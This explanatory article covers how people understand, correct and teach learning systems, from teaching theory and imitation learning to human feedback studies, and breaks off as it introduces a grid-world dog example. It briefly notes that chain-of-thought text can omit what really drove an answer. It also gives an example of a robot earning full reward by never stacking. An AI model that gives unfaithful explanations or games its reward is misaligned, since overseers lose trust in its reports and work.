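# Human understanding and teaching of learning systems as a constraint on AI design

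## What it means for a learning system to be understood and taught

A learning system is a computer program that gets much of its behaviour from examples, practice or feedback, whereas ordinary software gets all of its behaviour from instructions that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots and many robots are learning systems. Learning systems raise two questions that rarely come up with ordinary software. The first is how well a person can grasp what the system has learned, which is called comprehensibility. Researchers measure it by whether people can predict the system's output on new inputs (simulatability) or use the knowledge themselves. The second is how reliably and easily a person can change the system's behaviour as intended, which is called teachability. Computer scientists have written about both since the 1950s, and some have argued that engineers should choose which kinds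 of system to build on the basis of these two properties.

A household robot has learned to put the dishes away, but every few evenings it sets a large bowl on top of a small one and the stack tips over. The owner first has to notice the fault, which is easy when china breaks and harder when the robot only does it with the blue bowls. Then the owner has to work out the cause. The robot may have misread "stack the bowls by size", mistaken one bowl for another, let go too high, or stopped partway through the task, and any of these could explain the same broken bowl. Finally, the owner needs a way to correct the robot, and some reason to believe that the correction will last and won't make the robot worse at handling plates.

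### What the robot's knowledge is made of

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. Mathematically, it usually gives each available action a probability that depends on the current state. A policy can be written as symbolic rules, which are readable statements such as "if one bowl is wider than the other, put the wider one underneath". If a robot's owner could read its rules and found this comparison reversed, they would understand the fault and could fix it immediately.

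Robots in current research mostly run on neural networks instead. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a motor command through long chains of simple arithmetic. None of the parameters is a line about wide bowls. Training changes them a little at a time until the outputs improve. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compares a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, which had 9,760 parameters, with the largest language models, which have more than 400 billion. A system's architecture is what stays fixed while the parameters change: the parts, how they connect, and the form in which they hold information.

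A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Engineers adapt such models by fine-tuning, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Many language models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that this text can leave out factors that influenced the answer. An owner who reads it to learn why a robot put the large bowl on top could therefore get a fluent but wrong explanation. A model's monitorability is how well a reader can tell what it is doing from its chain of thought or other observable signals.

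### Understanding, correcting and directing

Someone who asks for a robot they can control usually wants to be able to understand, correct and direct it, and each of these abilities can exist without the others. Understanding the robot means knowing what it has learned well enough to predict what it will do with a bowl it has never handled. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after a fault, and directing it means telling it beforehand what to do.

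An owner can understand a system's fault and still have no way to correct it. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran two robot policies on 90 simulated tasks and sorted the instructions on which the policies failed by type of error. In about half of the cases, the policy misread the task. For example, when told to take "the middle bowl" of a row on the table, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. In nearly a quarter it picked the wrong object, in a similar share it reached the right target but moved too far or too weakly, and in 5 to 7% it finished the first step and abandoned the second. The middle-bowl error is easy to diagnose, but the correction method built by the same researchers cannot convey "the other bowl", because it turns a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief push added to the arm's motion.

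The same method also lets people correct a robot without understanding much about it. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it missed its grasps. A person then wrote one sentence for each failing run, taking 40 to 80 seconds each time, and successes with familiar objects rose from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. The person had to see when the gripper fell short and by how much, but did not have to know why. Such corrections can also do harm. When Kwon and colleagues applied one to all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail. They also wrote the corrections themselves, so the figures come from people who knew the method well. People also normally correct language models without understanding them well. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), matching models' goals to people's still depends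 on fine-tuning and on choosing training data, not on insight into what the model has learned.

A person can direct a learning system without understanding it or teaching it. *π0.7* (2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's account of its model of that name, describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company's engineers then tried to find out where the model had learned what an air fryer is. After a long search through the training data, they found two episodes of a robot closing one and some recordings from an outside dataset. All of these looked quite different from what their robot did, so the engineers could only guess where its behaviour came from, even though they could direct it step by step.

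Directing a robot also does not correct it permanently. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated kitchen robots that had stalled partway through a long task. About 3% of attempts got moving again under the original instruction, compared with about 13% when the researchers substituted the right next step. This did not change the policy, so the robot would need to be told again at the next stall. The gain lasted only after the researchers fine-tuned the policy on runs that had succeeded with coaching, which raised its success without a coach from 47.4% to 59.3%. Physical Intelligence likewise had to fine-tune on its air-fryer coaching before the robot could manage alone. The coach in the kitchen study was an AI model, and nobody has yet shown that an ordinary owner would coach as well.

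### The channels open to a teacher

The most direct way for the owner to teach the robot is by demonstration, moving its arm through a correct stacking by hand or by remote control. Demonstration conveys things that people cannot easily put into words, such as grip and pressure. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a company, Tau, that cleans homes cheaply with remotely operated robots in order to collect such data, because no archive records how hard to press on a mop. A demonstration does not give the reason for an action, however. If the large bowls happen to be blue, the demonstration fits "large ones underneath" and "blue ones underneath" equally well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) also explains that a policy that copies a person makes small errors, which lead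 it into situations the person never showed, where it makes more errors. One remedy is to collect new demonstrations in the situations the learner gets into.

Reward is a number that measures how well the system is doing, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. A reward defines success without specifying how to achieve it, so it suits tasks that the teacher cannot perform. But someone has to write the reward first, and a robot rewarded when no stack falls over can earn full reward by never stacking anything. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task also gives the learner little guidance during the task.

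A person can instead supply the signal live, by watching the learner and pressing "good" or "bad". This evaluative feedback takes little skill to give, but it is ambiguous. "Good" may mean that the action was right, or only that it was better than what the learner usually does. In the second case, the teacher is judging the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the learner's current policy would achieve on average. Teachers who judge by advantage stop praising an action once the learner does it regularly, and an algorithm that treats each press as a judgment of the action alone will misread the lack of praise.

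Praise and blame also carry very little information. Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a "child machine", a simple program that would reach adult competence through education. He argued that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the machine cannot exceed the number of them. One yes-or-no signal can at best halve the possibilities, so picking out one of a thousand ways to stack a cupboard takes at least ten perfectly chosen signals. An owner would need more, because their choices would be imperfect. Turing concluded that the machine would also need "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

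Preference is a compromise between cheapness and content. The system shows two short clips of its own behaviour and the person picks the better one. A learning algorithm then looks for a reward that would explain the choices. In the common version, if the clips earn total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model assumes that the person picks the first with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

so that equal clips give an even chance and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. Zhang and colleagues report that this can work with human judgements on as little as 1% of the system's actions, though each judgement means watching two clips. The person cannot say why one clip is better, and can only choose among things the robot already does. If the large bowl goes on top in both, the right lesson is not on offer.

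In correction, a person uses a takeover, a demonstration or words to show the system what it should have done or should do differently. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish correction from evaluative feedback because it supplies the right action as well as a judgment, and from guidance because guidance comes before the action. Correction carries more information than a button press, but its scope can be unclear. "Not that one" might be about this bowl, all bowls, or tonight's guests. Mirsky and colleagues argue that a learner should distinguish between feedback about a single action, a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference, and the limits of acceptable help.

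Instruction in words can teach the widest range of things because words can state conditions, exceptions and abstractions, as in "by size, except the glazed ones, which never go in a stack". It also requires more processing by the machine. Najar and Chetouani describe a sequence, dating from work around 1980, in which the system receives the advice, translates it into an internal form, turns that into something it can act on, merges it with what it already holds, and judges whether it helped. Words work best when the system already has the skill. Tao and colleagues gave several copies of one policy equal amounts of extra training data, and runs coached in words raised the success rate by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for human demonstrations. Words are poor at conveying fine measurements, and they can also reduce performance. Coaching throughout every episode lowered the untrained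 policy's overall success from 47.4% to 41.9%.

All the channels are limited by the learner's hypothesis space, the set of behaviours or rules it can represent and learn. If "by size" lies outside that space, the owner cannot teach it through any amount of demonstration, praise or explanation, and the robot will settle on the closest alternative it can represent. Mirsky and colleagues therefore ask that a learner be able to recognise when it cannot represent what the person is trying to teach.

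### Where a design constraint can apply

A design constraint is a requirement that rules out any design that fails to meet it, however well the design does otherwise. Under a fire code, for example, an architect may not give up the emergency exit for a better view. Here, the constraint would be that people must be able to understand the system, teach it, or both, and a network that stacks bowls superbly but that people cannot correct would fail. Meeting the constraint may reduce capability or require more computing power, and people in the field call the sacrifice made for a more understandable model the interpretability tax. Engineers can apply such a requirement to how the system stores knowledge, how people and the machine communicate, or how the system is trained.

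The argument about how a learning system should store what it learns is nearly as old as the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958; printed 1959), a symposium paper, proposed a program called the advice taker. Users would improve its behaviour merely by making statements to it, and would need no more knowledge of its insides than they need to instruct another person. McCarthy held that a program can learn something only if it can first be told it. He objected to storing behaviour in networks of artificial nerve cells because a small, interesting change in behaviour has no simple counterpart there. He proposed storing it as sentences in formal logic instead. From "I am at the desk", "the car is at home", and rules about where one can walk and drive, the program was to deduce that it should walk to the car and drive to the airport. Replacing one sentence would change the plan.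 Donald Michie's later criteria for machine learning also concern the form of what a program learns, as does the present dispute over looped transformers, language models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times before writing a word and can thereby reason without leaving text to read.

A constraint on the channel concerns which lessons can reach the network and places no requirements on the network itself. Turing's demand for a language was of this kind, and it is consistent with his remark that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The push added to the robot arm does not meet this constraint for most faults. Kwon and colleagues found that over 70% of failing instructions lacked the right target or plan, which no push can supply. The kitchen coach did better by wording each next step like the instructions the policy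 already followed.

The requirement can also apply to training, which must then make the system responsive to what people tell it. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on recordings labelled with the task, the individual steps, the speed and quality of the attempt, and sometimes a picture of the intended result. The model learns from these labels which of many recorded ways of doing a job goes with which request, though the labels do not make its network easier to interpret. The company found that training on all its data without such context did not give good results.

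### The view that scale is enough

Many researchers would say that none of these constraints is needed. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of this reasoning. Sutton observes that over 70 years, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the subject into their systems, made early gains, then plateaued and lost to general methods of search and learning that used more computation. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex for simple human schemes, and that designers should build in only the methods that discover such contents. Sutton writes about performance and does not discuss teaching, but his reasoning extends naturally to it. Taking instruction is a skill, and a system that learns enough about language and the world should acquire it too.

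McCarthy wanted a machine that people could instruct as they instruct each other. The systems that now come closest are neural networks, which store knowledge in much the form he thought unsuitable. One of them, π0.7, follows commands for tasks that were not in its training data. It depends on labelled recordings, but this is only weak evidence against Sutton, who can fairly reply that labels are more data and that nobody built knowledge of kitchens into the system. The disagreement is sharper over how systems store knowledge and the channels through which people teach them. It is also sharper over correcting a system than over directing it, because following a new command does not prove that a corrected fault will stay corrected.

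In support of built-in structure, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites Goyal and Bengio, who argue that a system will generalise reliably to unfamiliar situations only with built-in assumptions that scale does not supply. It also cites Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who compared networks that compute the forces between atoms and found that those with the symmetries of physics built in kept their advantage as the models grew. Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in. However, the advantage was in accuracy, not teachability, and in a domain where the right symmetry is known exactly. The paper finds no comparable measurement for models that work through language.

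## What mathematics says about teaching a learner

Suppose the household robot has to learn which bowls go in the cupboard. The bowls come in 1,000 widths, numbered from narrowest to widest. Those narrower than some dividing line go in the cupboard, and the rest go on an open shelf. Only the owner knows where the line is. This problem is small enough that we can count exactly how many examples it takes to teach the robot.

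The robot's hypothesis space contains 1,001 rules, one for each possible position of the line, including the two ends, where all the bowls go to the same place. An owner who wants the line between widths 612 and 613 needs two examples, bowl 612 in the cupboard and bowl 613 on the shelf. The first example eliminates every lower line and the second eliminates every higher one, leaving only one rule.

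Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this count into a general measure. A teaching set for a rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in the learner's hypothesis space. The teaching dimension of the space is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

TD(H) = max over rules h in H of (size of the smallest teaching set for h).

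Two examples are enough to teach any dividing line, whether there are 1,000 widths or a million. Goldman and Kearns required the examples to work on any learner that chooses a rule consistent with them. Without that condition, the teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code where merely mentioning bowl 612 means "the line is at 612".

### Two examples, ten questions or hundreds of random bowls

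If the owner only answers questions, the robot does best by asking about the middle width, then the middle of whatever range remains. Each answer, like a yes-or-no signal of praise, can at best halve the possibilities. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten questions are enough to identify one of the 1,001 rules. Goldman and Kearns point out that a learner who chooses the questions needs at least as many as the teaching dimension in the worst case, because any series of questions that identifies the rule is itself a teaching set.

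A robot that sees bowls at random needs many more. Suppose the owner will accept errors on 1% of the widths, or 10 of them. The robot can meet that standard by seeing at least one of the ten widths just below the line and at least one of the ten just above. A random bowl misses a given group of ten with probability 0.99, so n random bowls all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ. The chance of missing either group is at most 2 × 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 368 bowls. Finding the line exactly would take 1,500 random bowls on average, because the robot would have to see both 612 and 613. In *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) reports that the error in this problem generally shrinks roughly as 1/n with n random examples and as 1/2ⁿ with n well-chosen questions, while a teacher needs only two examples.

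However, simple hypothesis spaces can be hard to teach. Suppose a robot considers 1,001 rules about the dishwasher: "every bowl may go in", and, for each of 1,000 bowls, "every bowl may go in except this one". The owner can teach any of the exceptions with one example, the bowl that must stay out. But to teach "every bowl may go in", the owner has to show all 1,000 bowls, because each safe bowl rules out only one exception. Goldman and Kearns used a space of this form to show how large the teaching dimension can get. If the designer deletes the "every bowl" rule, the teaching dimension falls from 1,000 to 1, but the change would make little difference to a learner that works from random examples.

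Even a teacher who knows the hypothesis space may struggle to find the best examples. Goldman and Kearns proved that finding them is equivalent to the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Nobody knows a fast exact method, but a greedy method that always takes the set covering the most remaining items comes within a logarithmic factor of the best answer.

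### Teachers who do not know how the learner generalises

The two-example lesson works because the owner knows that the robot draws a line on width. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens without that knowledge. In one of its constructions, scaled here to 1,000 objects, each object has 500 measurements (width, weight, depth and so on) and the robot draws its line on just one of them. Two borderline objects are enough to teach the robot, but each measurement has its own borderline pair. An owner who does not know which measurement the robot uses, and cannot see what it has learned, has to label all 1,000 objects. If the owner leaves one out, a robot using the corresponding measurement can put its line on the wrong side of that object and still agree with every label it was shown.

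So how easily a learner can be taught depends partly on how well its teacher understands it. Here, an owner needs two examples if they can predict how the robot will generalise, and 1,000 if they cannot.

Part of the gain comes back if the teacher can quiz the learner. In the protocol that Dasgupta and colleagues analysed, the learner hands over its current rule after each lesson as a sealed box, which the teacher can test but not open. The teacher tries it on every object and raises the weight of those it gets wrong. The more often the learner gets an object wrong, the likelier the teacher is to use that object as the next example. If the smallest teaching set has t examples, there are m objects and N rules, and δ is the tolerated chance of failure, the expected number of examples is at most

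(1 + t log₂ 2m) × (ln N + ln 1/δ).

The teacher needs to know nothing about the rules except an upper limit on their number. For the 1,000 widths, with t = 2 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 227 examples, well under 1,000 but far more than the ten questions a robot could have asked for itself. The method also requires up to 22 rounds of 1,000 quiz questions each, and Dasgupta and colleagues say it suits machine learners better than human ones. In practice it can do much better than its guarantee. On an artificial set of 4,000 points, 19 examples brought a standard classifier to within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached when trained on all 4,000. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the method needed 4,445 examples. Liu et al. (2018), in *Towards Black-Box Iterative Machine Teaching*, likewise found that a teacher who cannot fully observe the learner can speed up its learning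 by giving it exams.

Teaching again takes fewer examples if the learner can report what it is unsure of. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a teacher who goes through the objects once in random order and gives the answer only when the learner replies that the rules it still considers possible disagree. With the line in the middle of the 1,000 widths, this takes about 14 examples on average. The k-th bowl shown from one side of the line needs an answer only if it lies closer to the line than all the earlier ones from that side. This has probability 1/k, so the expected number of examples for each side is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500, or about 6.8. The owner still has to ask about all 1,000 bowls, but only once each. A designer can therefore reduce the number of examples a learner needs by building in a reliable "I don't know", without making its internal workings any more readable.

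### Why a learner drifts away from its demonstrations

In all of these results, the teacher chooses the objects the learner sees, or they are drawn at random. When a robot carries out a task, its own actions partly determine what it sees, so the small errors of a copied policy can build up. If the robot sets one bowl down off centre, for example, it then faces a crooked stack that no careful demonstrator ever produced. The harm from this drift depends on the length of the task.

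Let a task last T steps, and let the robot choose a wrong action with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations from the demonstrations. Assume the worst, that after one mistake it never finds its way back. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the resulting sum. The first mistake falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs all the steps from there to the end, which is T − t + 1. Since every one of these probabilities is at most ε, the expected loss is at most

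ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the length of the task. For T = 100 and ε = 1%, the robot makes at least one mistake in 63% of attempts and loses 37 steps on average, although it was right 99% of the time in the situations it had been shown. The general guarantee is looser. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the robot's total cost exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε, which here is 100, the whole length of the task. *Physical AI* draws the practical lesson for robots: a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success, which depends on whether they cover the situations the robot will meet.

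### Labelling the learner's own behaviour

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The teacher first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. The learner then attempts the task itself, and the teacher records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, including these new labels, and tries again. After enough rounds, the training data contain the crooked stacks that the robot produces and the right way to deal with them.

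The guarantee then becomes uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Here u is the largest number of extra steps that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. When T = 100 and ε = 1%, the learner loses at most about u extra steps in total. If a competent person could correct any slip with the loss of three steps, that limit is 3, compared with 100 under the other guarantee. For a task twice as long, the limits are 6 and 400, although the task has only 200 steps to lose.

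This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- Mistakes must be recoverable. A bowl that falls and breaks cannot be put right, and in the worst case u is as large as T, which brings back the square.
- The learner must be able to represent a policy that errs rarely on its own situations. The ε in this bound is the error rate there, and it can be higher than on tidy demonstrations.
- The teacher must know the right action in situations that somebody else created, and must have the patience for many rounds. The number of rounds in the theorem grows roughly in proportion to uT.

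Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space. A person steered, and a simple controller learned from the screen image. More laps of ordinary demonstration did not help, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, where the teacher was a planning program, a learner trained on ordinary demonstrations kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so it never showed what to do when right up against one. On physical robots, people more often take over the controls than label each moment afterwards.

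### When demonstrations are enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that demonstrations alone can teach long tasks better than researchers had commonly inferred from these bounds for over a decade. It analysed learners trained on the logarithmic loss, which is −ln p when the policy gave probability p to the teacher's action. An action given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.6. The sum over a demonstration measures how improbable the whole run is under the policy. Training on this loss limits the chance that the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in the run, whereas the older argument lets that chance grow to Tε. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in performance then grows only in proportion to T, and labelling the learner's own behaviour brings no further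 gain in general.

Foster and colleagues' result depends partly on architecture. It holds when a single policy shares its parameters across all the steps, as a neural network normally does. If the learner has a separate rule for each step, the error again grows with the square of the number of steps. This helps reconcile the result with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth, even if it can question the teacher during training. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not get worse as the tasks got longer.

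*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who sometimes slips and a learner that should do what the teacher meant rather than copy the slips. If the teacher slips on 10% of steps, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 contains no slip. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the length of the task once slips are more frequent than about one per run. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable teacher what to do in situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds needed grows roughly with the square of the length. The general version of this result assumes that the learner knows how often the teacher slips and in what way, which would rarely be true when the teacher is an owner.

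Foster and colleagues' argument suits choices from a list, such as words or buttons, but a robot arm's movements vary continuously. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth policy that always gives the same output for the same input can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the arm, left alone, would settle after a disturbance. The demonstrations may fit two accounts of how the arm responds, and a policy that copies the teacher well under one can destabilise the arm under the other.

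Some architectures escape this result. A policy can commit to a short sequence of movements at a time, which engineers call action chunking. It can also be a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement, so that its randomness depends on the situation. In simulations, diffusion policies drifted less than a plain network, and chunking reduced the drift further. Even plain copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the teacher's usual path and the teacher's actions steady the system. These results fit the advice in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, to check the coverage of the data and choices such as chunk length before blaming a failure on imitation itself.

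### A goal that only the person knows

Instead of copying a teacher's actions, a learner can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations a reward that would make those actions good choices, then searches for a policy that earns it. Zhang and colleagues explain that such policies are often more robust than copied ones because the learner practises in the environment during training. The drawback is that most versions have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round.

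In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell extended the idea to a two-player game they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot both act, and they receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

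In such a game, the person's best move may be one they would never make alone. Suppose a clean bowl is worth θ to the owner and a clean plate 1 − θ, with θ = 0.52. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before leaving, the owner has time to wash two bowls, two plates or one of each. The robot then has time to wash nine bowls, nine plates or five of each. Two bowls are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1.00, so an owner working alone would wash two bowls. But the robot would then conclude that the owner cares much more about bowls and wash nine more, for a total of 11 × 0.52 = 5.72. If the owner washes one of each, the robot infers that the two matter about equally and washes five of each, for a total of 6.00. The owner gains 0.28 overall by giving up 0.04 at the start to teach the robot.

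This model gives the robot a reason to accept correction, because the person's actions are evidence about the reward the robot is trying to earn. The owner still has to anticipate what the robot will infer, and the robot needs an accurate idea of how people choose. If the robot starts by giving the owner's real goal a probability of zero, then under the rules of probability it stays at zero, whatever the owner does.

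### Lessons outside the hypothesis space

The same trouble can arise in the bowl cupboard. Suppose the owner wants only widths 401 to 600 on the shelf, because the widest bowls fit at the bottom of the cupboard. The robot can still represent only a single dividing line, with everything wider on the shelf. Its best option is to put every bowl in the cupboard, which misplaces 200 widths. The owner then correctly says that bowl 500 goes on the shelf. To comply, the robot has to move its line to 500 or lower, and every such line misplaces at least 400 widths, so the correction at least doubles the errors. If the owner then corrects a bowl of width 700, the line moves back above 700 and bowl 500 returns to the cupboard, so the robot would seem to have forgotten the first correction.

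DAgger's bound shows the limit for longer tasks. If the best policy the robot can represent still errs on 5% of its steps, the guarantee for 100 steps never falls below 5u, however many rounds of teaching the robot gets. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the same problem for learners that produce sequences, such as language models. With standard training, such a learner's error can exceed that of the best model it could represent by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. According to the paper, there is "little hope" of an efficient method that does substantially better in the worst case, but it leaves open whether access to the teacher during training would help.

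*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a setting in which a learner benefits from asking its teacher about situations the learner itself reaches. A learner that copies actions has to represent all of the teacher's habits, including those that make no difference, such as which hand reaches for a bowl. The learner in this paper only has to represent how good each action is, assuming that the teacher takes over afterward. The paper proves that this is enough if the learner can ask the teacher about its own situations, but not, in general, if it has only recorded demonstrations. In simulated control tasks, the method's advantage over others was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. The guarantee is weak for long tasks, because its upper limit on the number of questions needed grows with the fifth power of the task's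 length.

A larger hypothesis space is more likely to contain the lesson, but it can also make the lesson harder to single out, as the extra dishwasher rule did. If designers give the robot a small set of readable rules, as McCarthy wanted, its owner can work out how it will generalise, but the rules may not be able to express what the owner means. A large neural network can probably express it, but for any modest set of examples, some setting of the network's parameters will fit them all and be wrong about everything else, so the teaching dimension guarantees almost nothing. Training does not normally end in such a setting. To choose examples well, though, a teacher would need to know which settings training favours, and for large networks people know this only roughly.

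### Ordinary people compared with the ideal teacher

The theorems about teaching sets also assume a teacher who always picks the best examples. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, compared real people with that ideal. In their first experiment, 24 people taught a robot named Simon what counts as a "house" by arranging two paper shapes on a table. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square below, and the other three features, such as size, did not matter. The ideal lesson takes five examples: one house, then a second house that differs in every irrelevant feature, then three near misses that each get one relevant feature wrong.

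Only 6 of the 24 people narrowed the robot's possibilities down to the right rule, and they used about 11 examples on average. Most people sensibly began with a house, but only two changed all the irrelevant features at once. People had even more trouble with near misses, and only about a third of their examples of things that were not houses were as informative as possible.

In a second experiment, on a simulated robot, Cakmak and Thomaz explained the ideal strategy to ten people before they taught a new shape. Only one carried it out in five examples. Most handled the positive examples well but kept altering the same feature in their near misses, which gave the robot no new information. The advice still helped, as the robot classified everything correctly after about three examples, compared with six when people taught without instructions. Cakmak and Thomaz concluded that the person should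 supply the positive examples and the robot should ask about the near misses.

Their participants at least gave the robot a clear rule to learn. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) notes that work on learners that ask questions traditionally assumes an unbiased and consistent source of answers, and that people are neither. A robot that finds its dividing line in ten questions discards half of the remaining rules after each answer. If the owner carelessly gives a wrong answer about the first bowl, the robot discards the right rule and cannot recover it from the other nine answers.

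## Experiments on how people teach with praise and punishment

When the owner of a household robot presses "good", a standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats the press as a reward to maximize, even if the owner meant "yes, that bowl next" or "keep trying". To find out what people mean by such feedback, researchers have asked them to train simple simulated learners and recorded all the praise and punishment they gave.

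### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen contained flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot could turn between the shelf, the table and the oven, pick up objects, put them down, and use one on another. It had to mix the flour and eggs in the bowl, move the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt.

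People taught Sophie by dragging the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could click on an object to show that the message was about it. According to the instructions, the messages were feedback, and people could not tell Sophie what to do.

Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, the robot receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′, and updates the estimate:

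Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ × the highest Q available in s′).

The learning rate α, here 0.3, sets how much weight the new evidence gets. The discount factor γ, here 0.75, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The person's message served as r, and the algorithm ignored which object they had clicked on.

Seventeen of the 18 people taught Sophie to bake, but their messages did not fit the algorithm's assumptions. Fifteen people rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Because an empty bowl on a shelf is not progress in baking, Thomaz and colleagues took these messages to mean "pick that up next". Q-learning cannot use a reward as a suggestion. If Sophie has just turned to face the shelf and the estimate for turning is 0, a full-strength positive message raises that estimate to 0.3 but does not make the robot more likely to pick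 up the bowl.

People also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average), and most did so even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on. The average over the whole session was 0.77. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback because they had realised it was working even when the robot did not respond immediately. Many had noticed that Sophie seemed to improve in sudden stages, as a Q-learner does to an observer. They had also worked out that clicking on an object made no difference, and many stopped doing it.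 Their understanding of the learner was fairly accurate, but it led them to give more rewards later in training, even though Q-learning benefits more from early ones.

The participants knew more about machine learning than average, rating their experience at 3.7 out of 7, and a software fault interrupted four of the sessions. Still, misusing reward as guidance was so common that the researchers changed the learner instead of the instructions.

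### Changing the learner to suit its teachers

They made three main changes. First, they gave people a separate guidance channel, where right-clicking an object meant "use this" and the robot tried to choose an action involving it. Second, the robot responded to a negative message by undoing its last action where it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. Third, before acting, the robot looked back and forth between the objects it was choosing among, so people could see when it was unsure.

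*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) reports follow-up studies with 200 people. Guidance helped the robot, Sophie, learn better both from an expert who followed the best possible teaching plan and from ordinary players. A summary of the experiments by MacQuarrie (2012) reports that guidance cut the number of actions Sophie needed to learn the task by 39%. When Sophie showed uncertainty by looking around, people gave more guidance if it had many options and less if it had few. This resembles the mathematical result that a learner needs fewer examples if it can report what it is unsure of, although here people responded to the robot's gaze without an explicit question.

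Undoing also sped up learning and made people feel that the robot noticed their punishments. In another version, people could reward the robot itself, separately from its work. MacQuarrie reports that positive and negative rewards then became more balanced, which suggests that some of the surplus praise had been encouragement.

These changes made Sophie easier to teach, although the robot's policy was still a table of estimates that its teachers never saw.

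### A dog that earns more by never going home

Sophie's teachers used rewards to send messages. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task in which that habit would mislead a reward-maximising learner. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and must reach a house at the top right. It should follow a path up the left side and along the top, avoiding the other four tiles, which are a garden.

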